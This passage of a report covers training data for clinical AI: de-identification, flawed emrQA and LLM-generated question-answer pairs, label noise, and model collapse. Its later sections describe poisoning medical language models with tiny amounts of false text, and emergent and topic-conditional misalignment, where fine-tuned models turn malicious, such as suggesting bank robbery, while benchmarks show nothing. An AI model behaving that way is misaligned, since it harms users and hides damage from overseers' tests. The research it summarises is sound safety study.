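| Clinic visit, dose lowered to 60 mg | 15 March | 24 April | 25 March |

If the dates in the two notes are shifted separately, the clinic visit can appear to come before the discharge, as it does here. A program that looks for the latest dose would then return 80 mg, and a question-answer pair built from these notes would teach a model the wrong order of events.

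A date the program misses causes a similar error. Of the 271 identifiers left in the Greek notes, 55 were fragments of dates, mostly a month and year in the patient's history. If "surgery in May 2019" stays unchanged while every other date moves by a year, the surgery is a year out of place. The unshifted date also weakens privacy, because anyone who knows the true interval between two events could calculate the shift and recover the other dates.

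Vague dates and young children's ages need special rules. Hellemans and colleagues treat "May 2023" as the whole month, so shifting it by ten days gives "May/June 2023". They record young children's ages in units finer than years, because replacing "two months" with "0 years" would remove information that a paediatrician needs.

These rules sometimes fail. When the researchers supplied correctly marked dates and ages, their program failed to convert 0.8 percent of them in hospital notes and 3.0 percent in general practice notes, mostly because of unusual formats. When the program had to find the dates and ages itself, the failure rates rose to 3.4 and 6.0 percent.

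False names also have to be consistent. If a program renames Dr Lowell "Dr Price" in the discharge note and "Dr Ward" in the clinic letter, the doctor who was supposed to check Mr Hart's kidneys seems never to have seen him. The Greek tool reuses the same replacement when a name recurs in a document or working session. A training set that covers several years of a patient's care needs the same consistency across all the notes. Each replacement also has to be of the right type. Aghakasiri and colleagues found names in MIMIC-III tagged as addresses, so a program that relies on the tags would replace a person's name with a street.

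### Blanks or surrogates

Blanks and surrogates turn the same detection errors into different problems:

| Error | With blanks | With surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses a patient's name | The name stands out as real | The name looks like another false one |
| The tool removes a drug name | The reader sees a gap | A false name may replace the drug, with nothing to mark the error |
| The tool handles dates inconsistently | A missed date stands out, and most intervals are already gone | The record may contain a false order of events |

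Realistic surrogates therefore protect patients better when detection is imperfect. Rorris and colleagues acknowledge that their tool drew its false names from small lists that partly followed English formats, which makes a real Greek name easier to spot. Shifted dates also carry some risk. Hellemans and colleagues cite an external audit of the University of California, San Francisco, which has released more than 130 million notes de-identified with Philter. The audit found no leftover identifiers apart from dates and estimated that shifted dates put fewer than 0.025 percent of patients at risk.

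Surrogates keep training text close to the hospital notes a model will later process, which contain names and dates rather than blanks. But they make de-identification errors harder to find. If a tool mistakes "Parkinson" for a surname and blanks it out, the result is "___'s disease", which a simple search can catch. If the tool inserts a surrogate instead, the result could be "Bennett's disease", which a model may learn as a real condition. The Greek tool never takes surrogate names from a list of medical terms, so it does not turn one drug into another.

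Stronger privacy methods can make notes useless for training. Miranda and colleagues tested differential privacy on 102 Dutch intensive care notes. This method adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single patient, in this case by replacing words with others of similar meaning, chosen partly at random. At the strictest settings, fewer than ten labelled links between a drug and a disorder remained, too few to train a model to recognise side effects. Using a language model to remove identifiers first gave a better balance between privacy and usefulness.

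The argument for training on surrogates relies mostly on reasoning, because Burkin, Rorris and colleagues and Posada and colleagues measured how well tools find or preserve text, not how well a clinical model learns from the result. For question-answer pairs about a patient's course over time, consistent surrogates and one date shift per patient are still better than blanks, which remove much of what the questions would ask about. The hospital should keep a private list of every replacement so staff can check a suspicious term against the original note. Publishing the list would undo much of the protection, because readers could tell that any name in the training set but not on the list was real.

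## Question-answer pairs written by templates and language models

A model that answers questions about hospital records needs far more examples than clinicians have time to write, so developers have produced nearly all the large sets of question-answer pairs automatically.

### emrQA and its broken answers

The best-known template set is emrQA, the source of the earlier nitroglycerin example. Bardhan and colleagues counted 11 studies that had used it by September 2023, and no more than three that had used any other set of questions about records.

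*emrQA* (Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues, 2018) started from about 6,700 questions that physicians and other medical experts had asked about patients' records. A program replaced the drugs, diseases and tests in these questions with empty slots, and experts corrected the results to produce 680 templates. The researchers filled the slots from existing labels on 2,425 notes, generating an average of 187 questions per note.

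To answer each question, the program copied the whole line of the note that contained the marked term. Pampari and colleagues chose whole lines because clinicians need the context. For example, the answer to "Is the patient's hypertension controlled?" can change over time, so a line such as "Hypertension-borderline today" is more useful than a yes or no.

Copying a whole line of a note as the answer failed when a sentence ran over two lines. Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020) give an example in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*. A patient's note said "Clindamycin was changed to Flagyl", meaning that doctors had replaced one antibiotic with another, and an annotator had marked "Flagyl" as a drug. The program put the word into a template to make the question "Has this patient ever been on Flagyl?" and copied the line containing "Flagyl" as the answer. Because the line break came just before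 "Flagyl", the answer left out "Clindamycin was changed to" and included "By discharge, the patient was afebrile", which is about the patient's temperature.

Pampari and colleagues had checked the grammar of 500 questions and had a physician review their method for producing answers, but the broken lines remained. To find out how common these were, Yue and colleagues sampled 50 pairs from each of the two largest subsets, one on medications and one on relations between diseases, tests and treatments. Two experts scored each answer from 1 to 5, and human annotators wrote their own answers for comparison.

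| Subset | Identical to the human answer | Overlap in words (F1) | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medications | 26% | 74.7% | 3.92 |
| Relations | 92% | 95.4% | 4.75 |

Only 26 percent of the medication answers matched exactly, but most of the others contained the key information and merely included a stray fragment or lacked a phrase. These flaws are still widespread, because medication questions make up more than half of emrQA. Yue and colleagues tried to repair the answers with software that finds sentence boundaries, but could not reliably get short, complete ones.

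They then trained DocReader, an early question-answering program, on the pairs. It reached an F1 of 70.5 percent on medications and 94.9 percent on relations, close to the 74.7 and 95.4 percent for human answers. A better program could have raised these scores only slightly, unless it learned where the lines broke. The researchers looked at 50 of DocReader's errors in each subset and found that most of the answers contained the key information. For example, "He had no known drug allergies" counted as an error because the reference answer also included the heading "ALLERGIES".

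### Many pairs, little variety

Most of emrQA's pairs added little to training. DocReader did about as well with 20 percent of the medication questions, or 5 percent of the relation questions, as with all of them. Many of the questions are rewordings of each other, with an average of seven templates for each type of question. The questions are also easy, because in 96 percent of the sampled medication pairs and all of the relation pairs, the answer contained the key phrase from the question. A program could therefore find the right line by matching words, which would not work if the question said "metronidazole" and the record used the drug's other name, Flagyl.

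To see how much the programs had really learned, medical experts wrote 50 new questions about notes from MIMIC-III. Yue and colleagues tested DocReader and ClinicalBERT, a language model pretrained on MIMIC-III notes. Both had been trained on the relations subset.

| Test questions | Number | DocReader F1 | ClinicalBERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| emrQA's own test set | many thousands | 94.9% | 93.1% |
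| New notes, emrQA templates with new terms | 12 | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| New notes, reworded emrQA questions | 21 | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| New notes, new kinds of question | 17 | 35.4% | 48.8% |
| All 50 new questions | 50 | 53.3% | 60.2% |

F1 fell by 44 percent for DocReader and 35 percent for ClinicalBERT. Results on the first 12 questions suggest that unfamiliar notes and terms caused about half of the drop and unfamiliar wording caused the rest, but 12 questions are only enough for a rough estimate. Both models are long out of date, and a current language model can answer many such questions without any training on emrQA. The number of pairs in a set is still a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

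### How a language model writes a pair

A language model can write questions and answers from a note and the developer's instructions, without templates or existing labels. The process has five steps: choosing a note, extracting facts, writing the question, writing the answer and varying the wording. The examples below show what can go wrong at each step, using the invented note about Mr Hart, whose daily dose of furosemide rose from 40 mg to 80 mg.

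| Step | Error | Question | Answer in the pair | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a note | Unanswerable question | What was his kidney function at discharge? | Normal | The note mentions only a future test |
| Extract facts | Ambiguous time point | What dose of furosemide does he take? | 40 mg once a day | True before admission but not after |
| Write the question | Question gives away its answer | What was his dose after it doubled from 40 mg? | 80 mg | Nobody needs the note to answer |
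| Write the answer | Unsupported detail | Why did his dose go up? | 40 mg no longer controlled the swelling | Plausible, but the note gives no reason |
| Write the answer | Omission | How should he take furosemide at home? | By mouth, once a day | The dose is missing |
| Vary the wording | Uniform style | What was the patient's discharge dose? | 80 mg once a day | Fine alone, but thousands of others begin the same way |

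In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they built BRIE, a set of questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient to hospital. BRIE is for testing models, but developers could make training pairs in the same way.

The researchers took Stanford patients with at least 100 notes from before their admission. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the note a doctor had written at admission so that it would generate relevant questions, but the answers had to come from the earlier notes. A question about a symptom that first appeared at admission would have no answer in those notes, so the researchers instructed the model to discard such questions.

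The input to the model that writes the pairs can differ much more from the input to the model trained on them. In *StethoLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models such as GPT-4o to write 77,027 pairs about 16,125 recordings of heart sounds, breathing and coughs. The writing models received only each recording's labels, such as the diagnosis and the place on the chest, and not the audio, so anything else they wrote about the sound was a guess.

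Some developers have no real notes to work from. Li, Wang and Yu (2023), in *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 invent notes about people with Alzheimer's disease. In one note, a man is diagnosed with the disease in the emergency department, which the researchers point out is unlikely. A question-answer pair could match this note and still teach a model something false about medicine.

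**Extracting facts.** Gemini broke the BRIE patients' notes into short, dated statements and then removed duplicates, which cut the text by about two thirds. Some dates ended up looking more certain than they were, because the researchers told the model to treat "last month" as the first day of that month and to give any undated fact the date of the note. In Mr Hart's note, the dose he took at home has no date, so 40 mg and 80 mg would both carry the note's date, and only the words "at home" would distinguish them, if the model kept those words.

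Facts can also be lost at this point. Four patients still had more facts than Gemini could read at once, so the researchers dropped the facts from hospital stays that did not appear in the discharge summary. An answer based on the remaining list can be incomplete even if the model uses every relevant fact on it.

For each patient, Gemini wrote 15 questions, some about a single event and others combining several, and then chose the best 10. It had access to its earlier questions as it worked, which was meant to prevent repetition.

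Questions that give away their answers are hard to prevent with instructions. For *MedMosaic*, Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write 46,701 question-answer pairs about medical recordings and told it to avoid questions that medical knowledge alone could answer. They still found cases of a model without access to the audio using clues in the question to produce an answer.

Wang and colleagues tested their trained model with and without the recordings. A model judge accepted 47.8 percent of its answers with the recordings and 28.5 percent without them. The medical language model they had started from scored only 2.8 percent without recordings because it mostly declined to answer, as it should. Training had taught it to give a diagnosis even without a recording.

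When a language model writes the answer, the unsupported details it adds are often close to the truth, which makes them hard to spot. For a recording labelled "bronchitis" and "wheezing", GPT-4o added rhonchi, a different abnormal sound that also occurs in narrowed airways. For one labelled as severe pneumonia with crackles, it added that fluid had built up and air sacs had collapsed, which is a reasonable explanation of pneumonia but which nobody had recorded for this patient.

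Prompts can encourage language models to add details that are missing from the source data. The prompt Wang and colleagues published for comparing two recordings gave only the two diagnoses, but its sample answer described "coarse crackles". The language model therefore had to infer from the diagnosis what the patient probably sounded like. A model trained on these answers learns what pneumonia usually sounds like, whether or not the recording it is given sounds that way.

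Gemini's first versions of the BRIE questions were often more detailed than a doctor's would be, so it also wrote a more natural version of each. Physicians still found the phrasing realistic in only 73.3 percent of cases. The natural versions kept the original answers but left out dates and other details, which probably made some of the questions ambiguous. Cahoon and colleagues had a model propose other readings of 100 BRIE questions, and physicians accepted at least one for 87 of them. The question "What dose of furosemide does he take?" is ambiguous in the same way.

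Comparing models' answers with whichever reading fitted best raised the average share of reference facts in those answers by 0.12. Part of that increase is automatic, since the best of several scores cannot be lower than the first. But a training set with one answer per question would treat the other valid answers as wrong.

Generated text also varies less than clinicians' writing. In Li and colleagues' data, sentences from real notes and from GPT-4 both averaged about 17 words or word pieces, but the standard deviation was 12.7 for the real sentences and 4.7 for GPT-4's. GPT-4 produced few of the very short fragments and long run-on sentences that are common in hospital notes.

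### What reviewers found

Physicians and other clinically trained reviewers have checked several of these sets. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) built a different kind of set by having the language model Qwen3-Max draft 160 questions about four European heart guidelines. Of these, 100 described a patient from a published case report, and 60 asked for a fact such as a treatment threshold.

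| Set | What reviewers checked | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIE (Cahoon and colleagues) | All 675 pairs with complete reviews | 15 physicians, two per pair | 92.0% of answers consistent with the chart, 89.8% complete, 94.2% relevant; 508 pairs kept |
| MedMosaic (Rajgarhia and colleagues) | 145 of 46,701 pairs | Two healthcare professionals, one per pair | 72.4% accepted unchanged, 22.8% needed minor changes, 4.8% rejected |
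| StethoLM's training and test pairs (Wang and colleagues) | 70 of 77,027 pairs | One of the paper's authors, with clinical training | 80% accurate, 16% with unsupported explanations, 3% with invented sounds, 1% contradictory |
| Cardiology guidelines (Masimov and colleagues) | All 160 questions, but no reference answers | One specialist in internal medicine | 40 questions corrected, all 160 approved in the end |

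These percentages are not comparable across the sets because the reviewers judged the pairs by different standards. BRIE's physicians could read the patient's whole chart. Wang and colleagues' reviewer compared each answer with the recording's labels, so an answer that repeated a wrong label counted as accurate. The cardiology specialist judged whether the questions were sound, which doesn't measure how often a model would answer them correctly.

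The reviewers also defined errors differently. If an answer added a correct textbook explanation that was not in the source, Wang and colleagues' reviewer counted it as an error. MedMosaic's reviewers might have asked for a minor revision, as they did when an answer was too detailed for the audio. In BRIE, a physician could have marked the same explanation as irrelevant. Wang and colleagues consider such additions less serious than invented sounds because the medical reasoning is correct. In training, though, both these additions and the unsupported statements in doctors' discharge summaries reward a model for giving details that the input does not contain.

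Even within one set, errors can be hard to classify. Wang and colleagues classify the answer about severe pneumonia as an unsupported explanation. But the label was only "crackles" and the answer changed this to "coarse crackles", which by their own definition is an invented feature of the sound. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the difference between fine and coarse crackles matters for diagnosis. The true share of invented sounds may therefore be higher than 3 percent.

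The overall accuracy of 80 percent comes from ten pairs for each of seven tasks. Nine of the ten pairs for detecting a sound were accurate, but only six of the ten for listing possible diagnoses. The average would be different for the whole set unless the seven tasks are equally common. The sample of 70 pairs is also very small. If it were a simple random sample, the result would be compatible with an accuracy anywhere from about 70 to 88 percent.

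MedMosaic's sample is larger, but only one reviewer checked each pair, so agreement between reviewers is unknown. The 4.8 percent rejection rate represents seven pairs. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 2,200 bad pairs, though sampling error alone could put the number anywhere from roughly 1,100 to 4,500. Reviewers rejected some pairs because more than one option was partly correct. The developers may have made this fault more likely by asking for ten options per question, with wrong ones as close as possible to the right one.

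Automatic checks missed many problems in the cardiology set. Masimov and colleagues had already run programs to look for unanswerable questions, leaked answers and wrong numbers, but the specialist still approved only 20 of the first 32 questions in the first round and eventually corrected a quarter of the whole set.

### Which pairs to keep

Two physicians reviewed each pair in BRIE, and their disagreements show how much the result depends on the rule for keeping a pair. They disagreed about whether the answer was consistent with the chart in 41 cases, about its relevance in 32 and about its completeness in 116, or 17 percent of the 675 pairs. The figure of 89.8 percent complete therefore cannot be the share of answers that both physicians judged complete, because that share is at most 83 percent.

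Cahoon and colleagues report how many pairs remain as the requirements are added one after another:

| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Two complete reviews | 675 |
| Question consistent with the chart | 660 |
| Question clinically relevant | 550 |
| At least one physician found no fault with the answer | 508 |
| Both physicians found no fault with the answer | 308 |

BRIE kept 508 generated question-answer pairs. Requiring both physicians to approve each answer would have removed 200 of these, nearly 40 percent, because one physician had objected. This stricter rule would have lowered the approval rate for the same pairs from 92 percent to 56 percent among relevant questions.

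There are good reasons for the lenient rule. Cahoon and colleagues reviewed 50 of the disputed answers and found that most disputes were about how much detail to include and were unlikely to affect a patient's care. A strict rule might also favour easy questions, since a physician can find more to object to in a long answer about several hospital stays than in a single test result. But the lenient rule treats invented facts and missing details the same way, although an invented fact is a more serious fault. A developer could instead require both physicians to find the answer consistent with the chart and only one to find it complete. In BRIE, that would remove at most 41 of the 508 pairs.

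Test scores would not have shown which rule was better. Qwen 3.5 27B found an average of 73 percent of the reference facts both in BRIE and in the full set of 675 pairs, before physicians removed any. On 1,000 new pairs from 2026 that no physician had checked, it found 70 percent. Cahoon and colleagues conclude that they can refresh the test without new reviews because it stays about equally difficult. That is reasonable for comparing models on average, but it does not make the unchecked pairs safe for training, because a model can learn the wrong answers in them.

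### Evidence that generated data can help

The main argument for generated pairs is the cost of expert time, which also made it impractical to clean doctors' discharge summaries by hand. Invented notes also raise fewer privacy concerns, so a hospital can share them more freely than real ones, provided the model that wrote them has not memorised real patients' notes. Developers can also generate as many examples of a rare condition as they want, while a hospital may have only a handful.

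Li and colleagues tested all of this on real notes, although with labelled sentences instead of question-answer pairs. Two medical professionals marked signs of Alzheimer's disease in the notes of 76 US veterans, which gave 16,194 sentences in nine categories. GPT-4 then wrote 16,047 more from the annotation guidelines, without seeing any patient data. The researchers trained three small language models on GPT-4's sentences, then on the real ones, and combined the models' predictions by vote.

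Accuracy in telling whether a sentence contained a sign of the disease rose from 0.90 with real sentences alone to 0.93 with GPT-4's sentences added. It reached 0.94 when the researchers also added MIMIC-III sentences that another language model had labelled. These gains are larger than they look because a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 0.83, since there were five sentences without signs of the disease for every one with them.

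In the harder task of choosing among the nine categories, rare categories improved most, and a few categories got slightly worse. The smallest category in the real notes, ways of coping with the disease, had 343 sentences, and GPT-4 generated another 1,058. The uniform style of the generated sentences evidently did not cancel out the benefit, perhaps because the models were trained on real sentences last. But the training and test sentences came from the same 76 patients, so the improvement could be smaller at another hospital.

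The evidence from StethoLM is harder to interpret because a language model wrote the test answers in the same way as the training answers. After training on the generated pairs, Wang and colleagues' model answered 47.8 percent of the test questions correctly, according to the model judge. Three general audio models that had not trained on the pairs scored between 21 and 24 percent. The trained model scored 28.5 percent even without any recording, which was higher than the general models scored with one, so some of its lead must come from having trained on the same kind of answers. On recordings from other collections, its lead over the best general model shrank to about four points, 25.2 percent against 21.1.

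Questions that people wrote about real patients make a fairer test than generated ones. Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to explain discharge notes to patients. Language models generated all the training material, which consisted of 10,000 invented notes, questions about each note, and conversations between an educator and a patient. The model first learned from the conversations for 8,000 of the notes. For the other 2,000, it talked to a simulated patient, who then took a test on the note, and the patient's score determined the model's reward. An error in a test's answer key would have rewarded the model for explaining the note incorrectly.

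For the evaluation, experts wrote five to ten questions about each of 100 real notes, half from MIMIC-IV and half from a hospital system in Pittsburgh. Volunteers learned about one of these notes in a 15-minute chat with either the model or a person, without knowing which, and then answered the experts' questions about it. Jang and colleagues report that the model taught them better than people without medical expertise. The volunteers came from a university, so patients who find medical text difficult might have learned less. But the model could not have succeeded merely by imitating the style of its training pairs, because the volunteers had to answer the questions themselves.

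## What wrong training data does to a model

A model trained on many examples learns to predict roughly the average label of the records it represents similarly. Random errors partly cancel out in this average, while systematic errors shift it in one direction.

### Random and systematic errors

Take a group of patients whose records look alike to a model, and let p be the share of them who really have a disease. If a share e of all labels flips at random, the share of positive labels in the group becomes:

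e + (1 − 2e) × p

If 2 percent of labels are flipped, a group where nobody is ill has 2 percent positive labels, and a group where everyone is ill has 98 percent. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, groups at higher risk still have a higher share of positive labels than groups at lower risk. A model with enough examples would therefore still rank patients correctly, although its estimated probabilities would all move towards 50 percent.

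Systematic errors depend on what is in the record, so they can reverse the answer for one group without affecting others. Suppose that, of the 1,000 patients in the earlier dose example, 100 had a dose change, and 60 of those 100 are labeled with the old dose. The old dose is then the most common label for such patients, and a model that fits its labels well will give it. Collecting 100,000 labels in the same way would only make the model more certain of the old dose. If the 60 errors were instead spread randomly across all 1,000 patients, only about 6 would fall in this group, and the current dose would remain by far the most common label.

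Language models that label records make both random and systematic errors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that a model's answers can vary at random from run to run, and that it may also consistently misclassify certain topics or do worse on some groups' language. Running the same model several times and taking the majority answer removes only the random errors.

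The clearest experiment on this uses brain scans instead of text. In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) took a data set of 7,729 tumour images and deliberately introduced errors into the outlines drawn on the training images. They then measured how well the trained models' outlines overlapped with correct ones.

| Error in the training outlines | Loss of overlap |
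|---|---|
| Large random distortion of every outline | 4–6% |
| Every outline shifted by 5 pixels | about 10% |
| Every outline shifted by 30 pixels | about 53% for three models, 27% for a fourth |
| Half of the tumour missing, always the left side | 5–8% |
| On average half of the tumour missing, in random places and amounts | none |

*Quantitative Impact of Label Noise on the Quality of Segmentation* (2019) similarly found that outlines that were always too small or always too large harmed a model more quickly than a random mixture of the two did.

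Vorontsov and Kadoury's design made random errors look more harmless than they usually are. Their program drew a new distortion each time the model saw an image, so the errors could average out even for a single scan. But a wrong label in a hospital data set stays the same throughout training. In a separate test, they gave some images the outlines of other images and kept these wrong outlines fixed during training. The model did far worse than one trained without those images.

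Wrong labels do more harm the longer a model trains on them. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes how neural networks first learn real patterns and later start to memorise individual wrong labels. It also says that errors in cancer data usually affect some diagnoses more than others, so assuming that errors are evenly spread is often too optimistic.

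Models can still tolerate a fair number of random errors. In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology* (2025), models that classified tissue images tolerated about 10 percent wrong labels in a yes-or-no task and about 20 percent in two tasks with more categories. The 3.5 percent error rate that Germaine found in diabetes diagnoses in Dublin is well below that and made no visible difference in training. But these rates are shares of all labels, and only about one in ten women in the Dublin data had gestational diabetes.

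### Why rare findings suffer most

Suppose a data set has 10,000 records, including 100 from patients with a rare disease, and 2 percent of the labels flip at random. Two of the 100 true cases are then labeled negative, which leaves 98 correct positives. But 198 of the 9,900 patients without the disease are labeled positive, so only about a third of the 296 positive labels are correct.

| | Rare disease | Common disease |
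|---|---|---|
| True cases among 10,000 records | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct positive labels | 98 | 4,900 |
| False positive labels | 198 | 100 |
| Share of positive labels that are right | 33% | 98% |

In both columns, 98 percent of all labels are correct. Overall accuracy is therefore a very poor measure of the quality of the positive examples for a rare disease.

A model can still learn something from the 296 positive labels, but the signal is much weaker. Suppose half of the 100 true cases are among 500 patients with a known risk factor. Their real risk is 10 percent, compared with about 0.5 percent for the other 9,500 patients, so the risk factor multiplies the risk by 19. After the flips, 58 of the 500 patients (11.6 percent) and 238 of the 9,500 (2.5 percent) have positive labels, so the risk factor seems to multiply the risk by less than 5. If a risk factor is weaker or few patients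 have it, chance variation could hide the difference.

Systematic errors are worse here too. If all 198 false positives came from reports with the words "no evidence of", two thirds of the positive examples would contain that phrase, and a model would learn to treat it as a sign of the disease.

Wrong labels also distort a model's test results for rare findings. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a perfect diagnostic model on 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 had a disease. The program that supplied the test labels caught every true case but also marked 10 percent of the healthy patients as ill, which gave 1,900 positive labels. The model flagged only the 1,000 patients who were ill, so its recall appeared to be 53 percent. (The paper's abstract gives the program's error rate as 5 percent, but at that rate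 the apparent recall would be 69 percent.) With 3,000 true cases, the same 10 percent error rate would give an apparent recall of 81 percent.

The simulation assumed that the model and the labelling program made their errors independently. A model trained on the program's labels would probably repeat many of the same errors, and its test score would then be too high.

### Small doses of false medical text

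Far smaller amounts of wrong text can also matter in pretraining, where the data have no labels. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from the US health agency AHRQ's PSNet, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues simulated an attack by adding false medical information to a popular training data set. The false text made up only 0.001 percent of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026).

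*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke such answers, increased by 4.8 percent. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The increase in harmful answers is small, and ordinary questions might have produced less harm.

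Alber and colleagues also tested screening the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The screen had a recall of 91.9 percent, so it missed about one harmful answer in 12, and a precision of 81.3 percent, so about one in five of the answers it flagged was harmless. Screening answers avoids the need to find the false text in the training set, a task the cybersecurity review considers impractical for experts because the sets are so large.

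This study does not show that every training set with 0.001 percent errors is dangerous. Its false text was deliberate, so the errors did not cancel out as typing errors might. But a small overall share can also hide a high concentration of errors on one subject. If a rare disease takes up 0.01 percent of the training text, outdated advice about it amounting to 0.001 percent of the whole is a tenth of the training text on that disease.

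No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly, but fine-tuning studies provide good evidence that benchmarks can miss serious damage. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, all 17 fine-tuned models tested, including some trained on partly corrected data, scored within 0.31 percentage points of the original model. But when the models had to write their own answers to medical questions, a model judge rated the original at 93.2 out of 100 and the versions trained on uncorrected advice at 35.8 to 40.0. The fine-tuned models could evidently still recognise a right answer but no longer wrote one. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes from Alber and colleagues' study that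 benchmarks cannot be the main sign that a model is safe, and Epifano's results support that.

### Bad medical advice and misbehaviour outside medicine

Epifano was studying emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one narrow field makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training a model to write insecure computer code. Turner and colleagues then produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and needed to adjust only a very small part of the model.

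Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can have a large effect on its answers to questions outside medicine. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), 360 of 1,344 replies to such questions (26.8 percent) were misaligned. Bad sports advice had about the same effect, and bad financial advice had a somewhat stronger one.

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

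The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, but those trained on wrong answers gave malicious, illegal or unethical replies to unrelated questions. For instance, when a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers, which reviewers are less likely to notice, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

The OpenAI team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Such characters often give bad advice, so training can easily make the wrong answers more likely by strengthening them, which also brings out the rest of their behaviour. The researchers found an internal feature that is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced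 the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned copies. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, although several other features also had an effect.

### How much bad advice it takes

The OpenAI team mixed correct health advice with subtly wrong advice, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Misbehaviour outside medicine appeared once 25 percent of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, misbehaviour appeared only at 75 percent. The internal feature was already more active at 5 percent, when the behavioural tests still detected no misbehaviour.

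Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, found a higher threshold with the same model and the same number of examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets with 10 to 90 percent correct answers about health, finance, law and code. Outside code, wider misbehaviour became noticeable only when more than 75 percent of the answers were wrong. Performance within each field recovered reliably once at least half the answers were correct. The paper is inconsistent about smaller amounts. Its abstract states that 10 to 25 percent wrong answers "dramatically degrade domain performance", but the effect is described as insignificant in the results section. The paper is therefore little help to a developer deciding whether 10 percent wrong answers is acceptable.

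The number of bad examples may matter as much as their share. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used sets of 5,900 bad answers about careers, cars or education. Training on a random 5 percent of a set, about 300 answers, caused roughly as much misalignment as training on the whole set, while 1 percent was not enough. The researchers did not mix these 300 answers with good ones, so the result does not show that 5 percent bad data will corrupt an otherwise clean set. It explains why removing only some of the bad answers may achieve little. In Epifano's experiment, 28.5 percent of the model's coherent answers were misaligned when half the training examples were bad. Deleting half of the bad examples reduced their share of the set to a third, but the misalignment rate only fell to 26.3 percent.

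When Epifano replaced the same bad answers with correct ones instead of deleting them, the rate fell to 14.1 percent. Correct medical answers evidently counteracted the bad advice more than the ordinary chat in the mixture had.

Standard tests may also make the threshold look too high. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, of which 10, 20 or 30 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. With 20 percent poisonous recipes, a model seemed normal on the usual test questions but misbehaved when a question involved fish or the sea. The misbehaviour became more frequent as the share rose. By analogy, a model trained on bad advice about one drug might need testing with questions about that drug.

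All these data sets are very different from a medical training set with accidental errors, because their bad answers are deliberately wrong and consistently harmful. In the generated medical sets described earlier, reviewers rejected 4.8 percent of the MedMosaic pairs they checked and found faults in 20 percent of the StethoLM pairs, mostly plausible details without support in the source. An answer that gives Mr Hart's old dose of furosemide doesn't sound like something a malicious character would write, even if the error is systematic. If the OpenAI team's explanation is right, such errors should be much less likely to cause misbehaviour outside medicine.

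None of these studies tested that prediction with real clinical errors. The OpenAI team found some misaligned answers after fine-tuning on ordinary text written by people, but only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned beforehand. For a hospital data set with a few percent of accidental errors, the more likely harm is a model that gives wrong medical answers. Llama 2, for example, learned from the uncleaned discharge summaries to add unsupported statements.

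### Training on the last model's output

Language models now write parts of real records, so future training sets will contain their output. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 31.5 percent of US hospitals had deployed generative AI by 2024. It examines what happens if models keep learning from text that other models wrote.

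The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on real clinical notes and had it write a new set. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 on only the generated notes and had it write the next set. They did this for four generations. Because every generation started from the same model, any decline came from the data. The results below are for a collection of 790 notes of various kinds.

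| Notes | Distinct medical terms | Distinct words | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 656 | 18,970 | 17 |
| Generation 1 | 464 | 18,258 | 81 |
| Generation 2 | 379 | 10,988 | 214 |
| Generation 3 | 303 | 7,494 | 440 |
| Generation 4 | 222 | 5,850 | 787 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 17 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely continuations. By the fourth generation, the model could hardly predict real notes.

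Researchers call this decline model collapse. Rare findings disappear first. In a larger test with 216,307 radiology reports, the sample of fourth-generation reports no longer included masses, nodules or fractures but still included pneumonia and other common diagnoses.

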